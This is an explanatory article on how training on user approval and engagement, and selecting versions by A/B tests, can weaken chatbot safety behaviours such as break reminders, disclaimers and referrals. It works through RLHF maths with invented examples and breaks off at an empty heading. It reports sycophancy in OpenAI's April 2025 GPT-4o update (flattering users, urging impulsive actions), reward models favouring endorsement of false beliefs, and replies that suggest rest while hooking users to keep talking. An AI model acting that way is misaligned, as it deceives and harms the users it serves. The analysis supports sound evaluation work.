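# When an AI system's incentives undermine its own warnings, disclaimers and break reminders

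## Visible safety behaviours and the incentives around them

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude warn about risky plans, add disclaimers to medical answers, refer people in distress to a helpline and suggest a break after a long session. These are visible safety behaviours, meaning things a system says or shows to protect its user that anyone looking at the screen can see. The companies behind these chatbots also train their models, and choose between versions of them, using signals such as whether users liked an answer or came back the next day. Those signals can favour a chatbot that warns less, or that warns in a way that changes nothing. A visible warning is therefore weak evidence that it protects anybody.

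A small example is ChatGPT's break reminder, which OpenAI introduced for all users on 4 August 2025. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes it as a gentle prompt during long sessions. The sample image shows a pop-up that reads "Just checking in" and "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Its two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither is labelled as a way to end the session. According to Entrepreneur's *Is Your ChatGPT Session Going On Too Long?*, users have to select "Keep chatting" to go on, so ignoring the advice takes one click. OpenAI did not announce how long a session had to last before the reminder appeared, and it promised to keep tuning the timing. Social networks already had similar prompts, such as Instagram's Take a Break.

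In July 2026 OpenAI began giving teenagers "more frequent break reminders", according to its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). A month later it built the reminders into a separate version of the product for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the company automatically places users in that version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18. This time the reminders had a threshold of 90 minutes of activity within a three-hour window, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that some of the reminders tell teenagers they are talking to an AI.

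The post that introduced the reminder says OpenAI judges its success less by time spent than by whether users did what they came to do, and that it also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly. A break reminder can be compatible with tracking returns, since a user who logs off tonight and comes back tomorrow still counts as a success. But a reminder that annoyed people enough to keep them away would reduce returns, which gives whoever tunes it a reason to keep it mild. None of the three announcements reports how many people took the break. In 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use*, Zac Hall doubted the prompts' effectiveness "without seeing actual data", and noted that they gave OpenAI some cover from criticism in any case.

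### What the model writes and what the product displays

The break reminder is fixed text that the app displays on top of the conversation, not something the language model writes. But when ChatGPT suggests a therapist to a distressed user, the model composes that suggestion itself and may not do so the next time. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its account of how Claude handles talk of suicide. Its "model behavior" category includes training and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before every conversation. Its "product safeguards" category includes a classifier, a small separate model that scans conversations for signs of risk and triggers a banner with helpline details.

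A model's habit and a product feature can carry much the same message. In *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (May 2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Claude had for months been urging people to rest, sometimes repeatedly and often at the wrong hour, such as 8:30 in the morning. Some users found this thoughtful and others found it irritating. The cause was uncertain, but a deliberate wellbeing feature was unlikely because Claude receives no information about a person's usage. An Anthropic employee called the habit a "character tic" and hoped to fix it in future models. Two months later, Anthropic released a product feature with a similar purpose. *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes quiet hours and break nudges that users schedule and can dismiss. The nudges are off until a user turns them on.

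Different pressures act on the warnings a model writes and those built into the interface. Any round of training can change what the model writes, even if it is aimed at something else, such as a warmer tone. A sentence about seeing a doctor can therefore become less common without anyone deciding to remove it. A pop-up changes only when somebody at the company changes its threshold or wording, which button stands out, or whether it is on by default. Those decisions leave records inside the company and are judged by whatever figures the product team reports. The system prompt falls between the two, since people write it and can edit it at will, but it works only through what the model then says.

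### How training and selection push on behaviour

A chatbot's model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. It can then continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions, let alone give warnings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next step, supervised fine-tuning, in which the company trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. If many of those responses advise the reader to see a doctor, the model learns to do so at this stage.

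Developers then train the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores each one, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores derive from people's judgments. People cannot read and score every response that training produces, so developers use a second model, called a preference model, to do the scoring. In the standard procedure, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, people compare several responses to the same prompt, and the preference model learns to predict which one they would prefer.

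The arithmetic is simple. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and they use a common formula, the Bradley–Terry model. The preference model gives each response a number. If response A scores d points more than response B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

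Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. The formula has no separate term for warnings, so a warning raises a response's score only to the extent that the people comparing responses tended to choose the ones that contained it. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with, which limits how much the model can change to get a higher score.

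Companies combine several reward signals when training a model. OpenAI says it rewards answers for being correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules and liked by users, and that the weighting of these signals "shapes the behavior we get at the end of training". Its April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

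After training, a company has to decide which candidate version to release, usually with an A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions on real users. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Nie and colleagues ran seven-day tests and judged new versions by engagement, or how much people use a product. Seven of the eight versions they released after launch beat the baseline, by as much as 19.4% on their measure of depth. Selecting versions this way can change a chatbot's behaviour even if no reward signal in training affected that behaviour. If one candidate suggests breaks less often and its users stay longer as a result, a company that selects by usage will choose it, even if nobody notices the difference in breaks.

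The two routes also mix. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would give a response a thumbs up, or would continue the conversation within ten minutes of it. They then used the predictions to select responses for further fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a three-way A/B test of a chatbot trained towards responses likely to earn a "Love" reaction. A moderate version of the training raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and an aggressive version raised it by 28%. The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone.

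Optimization pressure here means the push that training rewards and product decisions give a system towards whatever scores well. It can arise without bad intentions. For example, Meta's annotators always answered a question about whether a response was "templated", meaning that it repeated a stock phrase found in many other conversations. That is a reasonable complaint about a chatbot, but standard disclaimers also fit the definition.

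The mental-health chatbot Ash is a stronger example, because its developers took evident care and still selected prompts for user retention. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes how they tuned Ash's system prompt over eight cycles, each with an A/B test of about 48 hours. Clinicians reviewed the candidate prompts, and the team rejected any that did worse on its safety or sycophancy checks. It then chose the remaining prompt with the biggest gain in next-day retention, the share of users who come back the following day. After correcting for the luck involved in picking winners, the team estimated a total gain of 13.2%. The team would have preferred a clinical measure such as change in PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, but surveys burden users and many people drop out of them. It used retention because the app logs it automatically and heavier use of Ash is associated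 with improvement on the questionnaire.

That argument is made in good faith, but it has a gap. People who were getting better anyway may have been the ones who stuck with the app. And a successful referral, after which the user found a human therapist and stopped opening Ash, would count as a loss. The safety checks would catch a prompt that weakened such referrals only if one of them measured referrals.

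### Causal effect, and what makes a behaviour cosmetic

The causal effect of a safety behaviour is the difference in an outcome between a system with the behaviour and the same system without it. For the break reminder, the outcome might be how much longer people chat after reaching the threshold. Comparing people who saw the reminder with people who did not would make it appear to lengthen sessions, because only people in long sessions see it. Counting everyone who leaves just after the reminder overstates how many people it prompts to leave, because some would have left anyway. Suppose 30% leave within five minutes of the reminder, but 28% of equally long sessions would have ended in those five minutes without it. The effect is then two percentage points.

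Random assignment solves this, since the two groups then differ only by chance and by the behaviour under test. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) used it on a different problem. The study invited people who had posted toxic comments online, then randomly assigned them either to talk with a chatbot meant to change their conduct or to a control group that had no such conversation. It found no statistically significant difference between the groups on six later outcomes, including the toxicity of their comments and whether moderators removed any. The chatbot may still have had an effect too small for the study to detect, but the result shows that the existence of an intervention is little evidence that it works.

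A safety behaviour is cosmetic when it has little or no causal effect on the outcome it is meant to change. The term describes the behaviour's effect, not the motive behind it. A behaviour can also be cosmetic for one outcome but not for another. For example, a break reminder could have no effect on session length but still make some users think about their habits.

### Four failures, and a fifth thing that resembles them

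Optimization pressure can undermine a safety behaviour in four ways, which require different tests. In the most obvious case, the behaviour disappears. For example, a chatbot that used to end its comments on lab results with advice to consult a doctor stops doing so after an update. Anyone who kept the old answers can detect this by comparing them with the new ones.

A safety behaviour can also remain in place while the text around it undermines it. For example, a companion chatbot might suggest that a lonely user call a friend, then tell her in the next sentence that nobody understands her the way it does. Anyone measuring safety by counting referrals would score this conversation as a success.

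A safety behaviour can also remain for most users but be missing for those who need it. Anthropic found that its Claude Opus 4.5 model responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of test scenarios that ran over several turns. For the older Opus 4.1, the figures were 97.2% and 56%. The longer tests also grade more things, such as whether the model asks clarifying questions, so length alone may not explain the drop. Even so, single-message tests alone would have made the two models look nearly equal, although they were 30 points apart in the multi-turn tests, which are closer to the setting where a person in trouble is likely to be. According to Consumer Reports, OpenAI has also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can degrade over long conversations.

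Finally, people may ignore the behaviour even when it appears every time, to the right people, and nothing around it contradicts it. A user who has seen the break reminder twenty times may press "Keep chatting" without reading it. Psychologists call this weakening response to a repeated message habituation. It is a reason to be cautious about reminding teenagers more often, because they would also get more practice at dismissing the reminders.

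Some safety behaviours are ineffective from the start, even without incentives that undermine them. Laws in New York and California require chatbots to remind people regularly that they are not talking to a human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarizes an argument by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo that people attached to a chatbot generally know what it is already. They say many people confide in it because a machine will not judge them or gossip, and that the reminder may deepen an isolated person's distress. Their opinion paper draws on other people's studies, and they did not test the legally required reminders. If they are right, the measure fails because legislators misunderstood why people get attached to chatbots, not because companies wanted more engagement.

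A reminder that people have learned to ignore looks the same from the outside as one that was badly designed and never worked. The difference shows in the first few exposures, when a reminder that people later habituate to still has an effect and a badly designed one has none. This matters for deciding what to do next, because protecting a badly designed reminder from commercial pressure won't make it work.

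This suggests an order for evaluating a particular warning. The evaluator should start with the incentives, because companies often describe them in public and they indicate where to look. Before looking at the data, the evaluator should use them to write down a prediction of which behaviours will weaken and for whom. The next step is to count how often the behaviour still appears, and for which users, and to check whether the rest of the conversation is consistent with it. Testing the effect on people comes after that, since a randomized trial is expensive and there is little sense in running one on a warning that half its intended audience never sees. The evaluator should then find out what the company measured when it decided to keep the feature, and what result would have led it to drop it. Repair comes last because it depends on the cause. If training has weakened a disclaimer, the reward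 needs to change, but changing the reward won't help with a pop-up that people click through without reading.

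## Find out what the system is rewarded for

An evaluator starts by listing every signal that changes the model or helps decide which version the company releases. Training rewards and the example answers used in fine-tuning change the model. Release decisions can depend on A/B tests, expert trials, growth targets and offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts that a company runs before launch. Companies describe many of these signals in launch posts and research papers, and journalists have uncovered others.

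The evaluator then checks whether each signal rises or falls when the safety behaviour occurs. It helps to check this separately for users who ignore the advice and users who take it. Paid raters who read "It's late, you should get some sleep" don't learn whether the user slept, so their scores are the same in both cases. Session length depends on when the user leaves, regardless of what the chatbot wrote.

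The table below applies this to a chatbot that tells someone at 2 a.m. to stop and rest. The entries are predictions based on how each signal works, not measurements, and a real product will have its own list of signals.

| Signal | Used for | If the user ignores the suggestion | If the user stops and rests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters' preferences | Training | Rises if raters find it caring, falls if they find it preachy | Same |
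| Grading against written safety rules | Training | Rises if the rules call for such suggestions | Same |
| Thumbs up or down | Training and release | Falls if the suggestion annoys the user | Unclear, since a user who leaves may not rate anything |
| Whether the user sends another message | Training | Rises | Falls |
| Session length | Release | Little change | Falls |
| Return the next day | Release | Little change, unless the user is annoyed enough to stay away | Unclear |
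| Offline safety tests | Release | Rises only if a test looks for the suggestion | Same |

Suggesting a break reduces session length and further messages only when users follow the advice. A chatbot selected for longer sessions and more messages is therefore not penalized for suggesting rest in a way that nobody acts on. Safety rules and offline tests can keep the suggestion in place, but they check only whether the chatbot makes it, not whether users rest. A product with these seven signals could end up reliably suggesting breaks without changing what users do. Where an entry is unclear, the evaluator should leave it marked as unclear until there is data.

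### Training a chatbot to keep people talking

Some products have one dominant signal, which makes it easy to see what the system is rewarded for. On the Chai app, people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make those bots more engaging so that users would return. They trained a reward model, which scores replies much as a preference model does, but took the labels from the app's logs rather than paying people to compare replies. Under one scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K set to 1, every reply counted as engaging except the last one in the conversation, which the user didn't answer.

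The app then generated several replies at each turn, scored them and displayed only the highest-scoring one. This is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidates. It changes what users see without changing the underlying model. In A/B tests, the method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70%. In a further test that followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days, retention rose by more than 30%. The gain in conversation length kept growing as the training set grew from 62,000 logged replies to 24 million, with no sign of levelling off.

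The labels Irvine and colleagues used would discourage warnings and rest suggestions, though they did not study either. If a bot tells a tired user to go to bed, that reply gets a zero if the user goes and a one if the user keeps typing. Suppose a bot would suggest rest in half of its replies to such a user, and the reward model always scored those replies below the others. If the system showed the highest-scoring of four candidates each turn, the user would see a suggestion only when all four contained one, which happens about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). A real reward model would be less consistent, so the drop would be smaller.

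### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

General-purpose chatbots learn from a mixture of signals, and the weight given to each signal matters as much as the behavior it encourages. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is a useful case because the company published a fairly detailed account of how it trained the update and decided to launch it.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. One was the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory also seemed to worsen sycophancy in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did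 so broadly.

This can happen while the primary signal stays in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a frank answer scores 2 points higher than a flattering one on the primary signal but 3 points lower on predicted thumbs ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and thumbs ratings 0.2, the frank answer leads by 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 point. At equal weights it trails by half a point, so training favours flattery. OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave these signals. Without the weights, an outsider who knows that a company rewards safety can't tell whether safety outweighs approval when the two conflict.

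The checks before launch had the same gap. None of them tracked sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and in the A/B test the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on subjects such as suicide and health. The company was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects users' views and moods back at them, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process.

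The only warning came from the experienced staff who talk to each new OpenAI model before release, a step the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style and hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It launched "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", a decision it later called wrong.

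The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was behaving badly. It was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The company changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so people outside the company can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that signal rather than the other changes. The evidence about the launch decision is firmer, because OpenAI was describing its own choice to give A/B results and user approval more weight than the testers' doubts.

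OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before launch, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases run an opt-in trial phase. In a shorter statement earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is an improvement when users come to regret bad advice, but it does less for those who never find out the advice was bad.

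### Usage targets and launch decisions

OpenAI's account of the launch emphasizes that users liked the model, while reporting puts more weight on whether they came back. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation of the episode. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and reported that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, but the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed users returning. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure. But an evaluator would record users' approval and their return separately, because a person can like a break reminder that leads them to use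 the product less.

OpenAI was training GPT-4o on users' choices before the April update, according to a news article, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. ChatGPT collected these choices by asking users to pick between two responses, millions of times a day. People involved in the training said the company called this "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on these choices showed little improvement on internal tests of subjects such as science and reasoning. But those versions were popular, and engineers kept using the choices in later updates despite warnings from some staff.

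Usage became an explicit target later in 2025. The Decoder, drawing on the Times, reports that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October over "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". OpenAI wanted 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Gizmodo adds that executives thought the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and that around the same time OpenAI announced it would relax some restrictions and allow more "personality". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says the company also had a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, which it missed.

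A target for daily users counts someone who sends one message the same as someone who sends two hundred, so it is consistent with OpenAI's stated view that time spent matters less than whether people got what they came for. But a company-wide goal doesn't show that any particular version shipped because of it. The evidence that usage influenced a launch is much stronger for April, where the reporting describes a specific disagreement and how the company settled it.

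Some users do object to added protections. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. They complained that its successor, GPT-5.2, did not understand them in the same way, partly because OpenAI had added guardrails to detect possible health concerns and discourage close attachment to the chatbot. They were a small and unusually devoted group, so their complaints are weak evidence of what the average user thinks.

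### What users approve of in real conversations

The thumbs row of the table is hard to fill in by reasoning alone, since a user might thank a chatbot for its concern or resent it. The best evidence comes from conversations with Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team that included Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million of them from one week in December 2025. It used an automated classifier to look for three risks: that a conversation could distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgments, or lead the user to act against their own values. The paper calls this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript can show a risk without showing what happened afterwards.

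The categories partly depend on whether ordinary safety behaviours are missing. In Anthropic's example, a user with generic symptoms fears a rare disease. The conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if Claude confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats, but none if Claude points out that many conditions share those symptoms and recommends a doctor. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, distortion of beliefs, occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

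To measure user approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often to interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions than to the average interaction. A developer that trained a model directly on these ratings would risk rewarding it more for confirming a user's self-diagnosis than for giving a referral.

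Ratings fell below average when the conversation contained signs that the user had already made a distorted value judgment or acted against their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The low ratings may partly reflect people changing their minds once they see the consequences, but they are also partly built into the definition, because the classifier identified many of these cases by their expressions of regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still gave above-average ratings. Asking these users for feedback later would not correct the signal, because they had not noticed anything wrong.

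Sharma and colleagues acknowledge limits to what the ratings can establish. Users chose whether to rate, so unusually good and unusually bad conversations are probably overrepresented. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. Their classifier also made mistakes, and another company's chatbot may attract different people. The comparison shows that the risky conversations were popular, but not that the risky part made them popular.

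They also tested whether a preference model used in training would have the same bias as raw ratings. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations in which the next reply might take over a user's judgment, and kept the 360 most likely to draw such a reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each. They applied best-of-N sampling, the method Chai had used, with a standard preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For comparison, they included one artificial scorer that avoided the risky replies whenever it could and another that always picked them.

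Choosing among more candidates with the standard preference model did not substantially change the share of risky replies. This model therefore lacked the apparent bias of the thumbs data, which is a reason to give paid raters and product users separate rows. But if a developer added a thumbs signal that favoured risky replies, a preference model with no clear leaning would not counteract it.

The prompts were synthetic and deliberately difficult, so the result does not predict how often such replies occur in normal use. The grader that labelled the replies was also noisy. It sometimes gave different labels to replies with no apparent difference, and sometimes to replies with identical advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". A developer that used such a grader as a reward could end up teaching the model to add the phrase without changing its advice.

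Another possible explanation for the high ratings, according to Sharma and colleagues, is that people have a robust desire to defer. Someone exhausted by a decision may want to be told what to do, and may be no worse off for it. Under their framework, deferring to someone is harmful only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgments and actions at odds with the person's own values. If this explanation is right, the ratings accurately reflect what people want. A model trained on them would still learn to hand down verdicts, but the case for correcting that incentive is weaker if users knowingly prefer verdicts.

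### Whether people prefer and return to agreeable models

A randomized experiment can separate the effect of a chatbot's agreement from everything else in a conversation, which ratings from real use cannot do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the most realistic, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to take their side or not.

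People whose chatbot agreed with them were about 25% more convinced they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated its responses about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Rewarding a chatbot for quality ratings or return visits would therefore favour agreeing with people, even though this left them less willing to repair the relationship.

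The comparison probably exaggerates the reward for agreement. In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Most warnings are much gentler than the second instruction. The study had no neutral version because participants often took neutral answers as agreement. The 13% also reflects what participants said they intended to do right after one conversation, not whether they came back.

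A later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), did include a neutral chatbot. In it, 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots in random order. One agreed with them, one stayed impartial and one challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice.

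Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, assigning some to an agreeable chatbot, some to a neutral or challenging one, and some to none. People consistently felt more understood by the agreeable chatbot than by the neutral one and found it more helpful. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Because the study set the schedule of conversations, it cannot show how often people would have returned by themselves. But the results suggest that people don't tire of agreement within three weeks, so a company may not be able to rely on longer-term satisfaction to correct the bias in quick ratings.

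People's preferences also depend on how the question is worded. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared models' original answers to personal questions with answers from retrained versions. People favoured the originals when asked simply which they preferred, but chose the retrained versions more often when asked to take self-discovery into account, though not significantly more than half the time. An entry that reads only "human preference" is therefore incomplete. The evaluator needs to know the exact question the company asked and whether people answered it before or after living with the advice.

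## Predict what training on user approval will do to a warning

An evaluator can use a list of signals to predict whether training will strengthen or weaken a warning, but not how large the effect will be. A standard formula gives an estimate of both if the evaluator can estimate how likely each kind of reply was before training and how much reward it earns.

With the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, training looks for the mix of replies with the highest value of

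average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of each reply's new probability to its old one, averaged over the replies the new model gives. It is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. β (beta) is a positive number that sets how heavily the distance counts.

At the best mix, shifting a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. That happens when reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability) has the same value for every reply. Rearranging gives

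new probability = old probability × e^(reward/β) / Z

The formula applies to one point in one conversation. The old probability is the chance that the starting model gives a particular reply, and the new probability is the chance after training. The reward is that reply's score, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Z is the sum of old probability × e^(reward/β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100%. A small β makes the penalty weak, so training pushes harder towards high scores. When β is 0.1 and one reply scores 0.1 more than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by 2.7. If it scores 0.5 more, training multiplies that ratio by 148.

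Real training only approximates this result, because it runs for a limited time on a limited number of conversations. The formula is still a good guide to which replies will become more likely.

### A rest suggestion at 3 a.m.

Suppose a user is still chatting at 3 a.m. and the model has three possible replies. Reply A suggests sleep and says goodnight. Reply B suggests sleep but adds a hook, such as "before you go, what did she write back?" Reply C continues the conversation without mentioning sleep. The developer trains the model on predicted user approval but also wants it to look after people, so the developer adds 0.3 to the reward of any reply that suggests rest. The numbers are invented, and β is 0.1.

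| Reply | Before training | Approval | Bonus | Total reward | e^(reward/β) | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: suggests rest, lets the user go | 80% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 148 | 4.5% |
| B: suggests rest, adds a hook | 10% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 22,026 | 84.1% |
| C: continues | 10% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 2,981 | 11.4% |

Rest suggestions slip only from 90% to 88.6% of replies. Replies that let the user go fall from 80% to 4.5%.

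Rewarding the text of a safety behaviour can preserve only the text. Here, the bonus preserves the rest suggestion. Without it, reply C would take over and only about 28% of replies would suggest rest. But the bonus cannot stop B from displacing A, because both replies earn it. A starts out eight times as likely as B, but training divides that ratio by 148 because B scores 0.5 more.

Changing β shows what happens as the developer pushes harder:

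| β | Replies that suggest rest | Replies that let the user go |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 80% |
| 1 | 87.7% | 72.7% |
| 0.2 | 81.8% | 32.4% |
| 0.1 | 88.6% | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 98.2% | 0.04% |

The share of replies that suggest rest falls at first, then rises above its starting level, because B eventually beats C as well as A. At a β of 0.05, a team that counted rest suggestions would record an improvement from 90% to 98%, although almost no reply would let the user leave.

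### When a behaviour becomes more common

The formula also implies that training makes any given behaviour more common exactly when the average of e^(reward/β) is higher for replies that have the behaviour than for replies that lack it. Both averages weight each reply by how likely the starting model was to give it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived this test in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* for the habit of endorsing users' false beliefs, though their β is the inverse of the one used here.

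In the 3 a.m. example, the averages are 2,579 for replies that suggest rest and 2,981 for the reply that doesn't, so rest suggestions become slightly less common. The averages are 148 for the reply that lets the user go and 12,504 for the others, so letting the user go becomes far less common. The exponential gives great weight to the best-scoring replies. A rare variant of a warning that users love can therefore determine whether warnings as a whole become more or less common, even if the typical warning scores badly.

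The size of the change also depends on how much the starting model's replies vary. If the model gives a warning in nearly every conversation, or in almost none, training has little to select from, so the frequency of warnings changes little unless the difference in reward is very large.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored all 128 with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the best-scoring of several replies made endorsement more common on those prompts and less common on the prompts where corrections scored higher. Training on a single reward can therefore make a model more honest in most conversations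 and less honest in a large minority.

The experiment is a limited guide to commercial chatbots, whose reward models are private, and it tested factual corrections rather than safety warnings. But a developer could test warnings the same way, by writing pairs of replies that differ only in whether they let the user end the conversation, or only in whether they mention a risk, and scoring both replies with the reward model before training.

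Nie and colleagues describe a less demanding check that Meta already uses for style. It compares how often features such as emojis or a stock phrase appear in the replies that annotators chose and in those they rejected, which reveals patterns that training might exaggerate. The same comparison would work for disclaimers and referrals. Meta's existing measures could instead discourage warnings, because its teams track "preachy tone" as a fault to reduce, and a warning about a user's plans can easily sound preachy.

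### What happens to things the reward leaves out

In the 3 a.m. example, the reward doesn't measure whether the user stops. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general result about such omissions. They model a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine that maximizes a proxy, a stand-in objective that includes only some of those attributes. If the machine's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value.

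The result requires that the person benefit from more of every attribute and that the proxy rise with every attribute it includes. The attributes must also compete for a limited resource, so that giving up some of one makes room for more of another, and the machine must push the proxy to its maximum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little and use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy. This would increase the proxy, so the proxy could not already have been at its maximum.

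That alone doesn't make the person worse off, since the gains might outweigh the losses. But a second theorem covers cases where no attribute can grow or shrink without limit while the person stays above a given level of wellbeing. (Formally, the set of feasible states at or above any given level must be compact.) In those cases, maximizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's wellbeing below any level, however low, as long as the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

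Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but include only the first two in the proxy. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and falls, so a short trial could look like a success.

The 3 a.m. conversation meets the condition about limited resources, because time spent chatting takes away from the user's sleep. A one-line disclaimer that no user minds may not meet it, since removing the line would gain nothing. The theorem also assumes complete optimization, which the penalty in reward training prevents. In the example, 4.5% of replies still let the user go, whereas complete optimization would leave none.

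Adding a small reward for the safety behaviour may not solve the problem, because suggesting rest is only a means to getting the user to rest. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses rewards that conflate the two. In its main example, reaching the goal brings a large reward M but commits the machine to a very long stretch in an ordinary state afterwards. If the proxy reward also gives a little for being at the step before the goal, the machine can collect an average of M/20 by staying at that step, which is more than it would average by finishing. A chatbot that received 0.3 for every rest suggestion, with training that added up rewards over a whole conversation, would be in a similar position. It could collect that reward a dozen times from a user who stayed until five, but would stop collecting it once the user went to bed.

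### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

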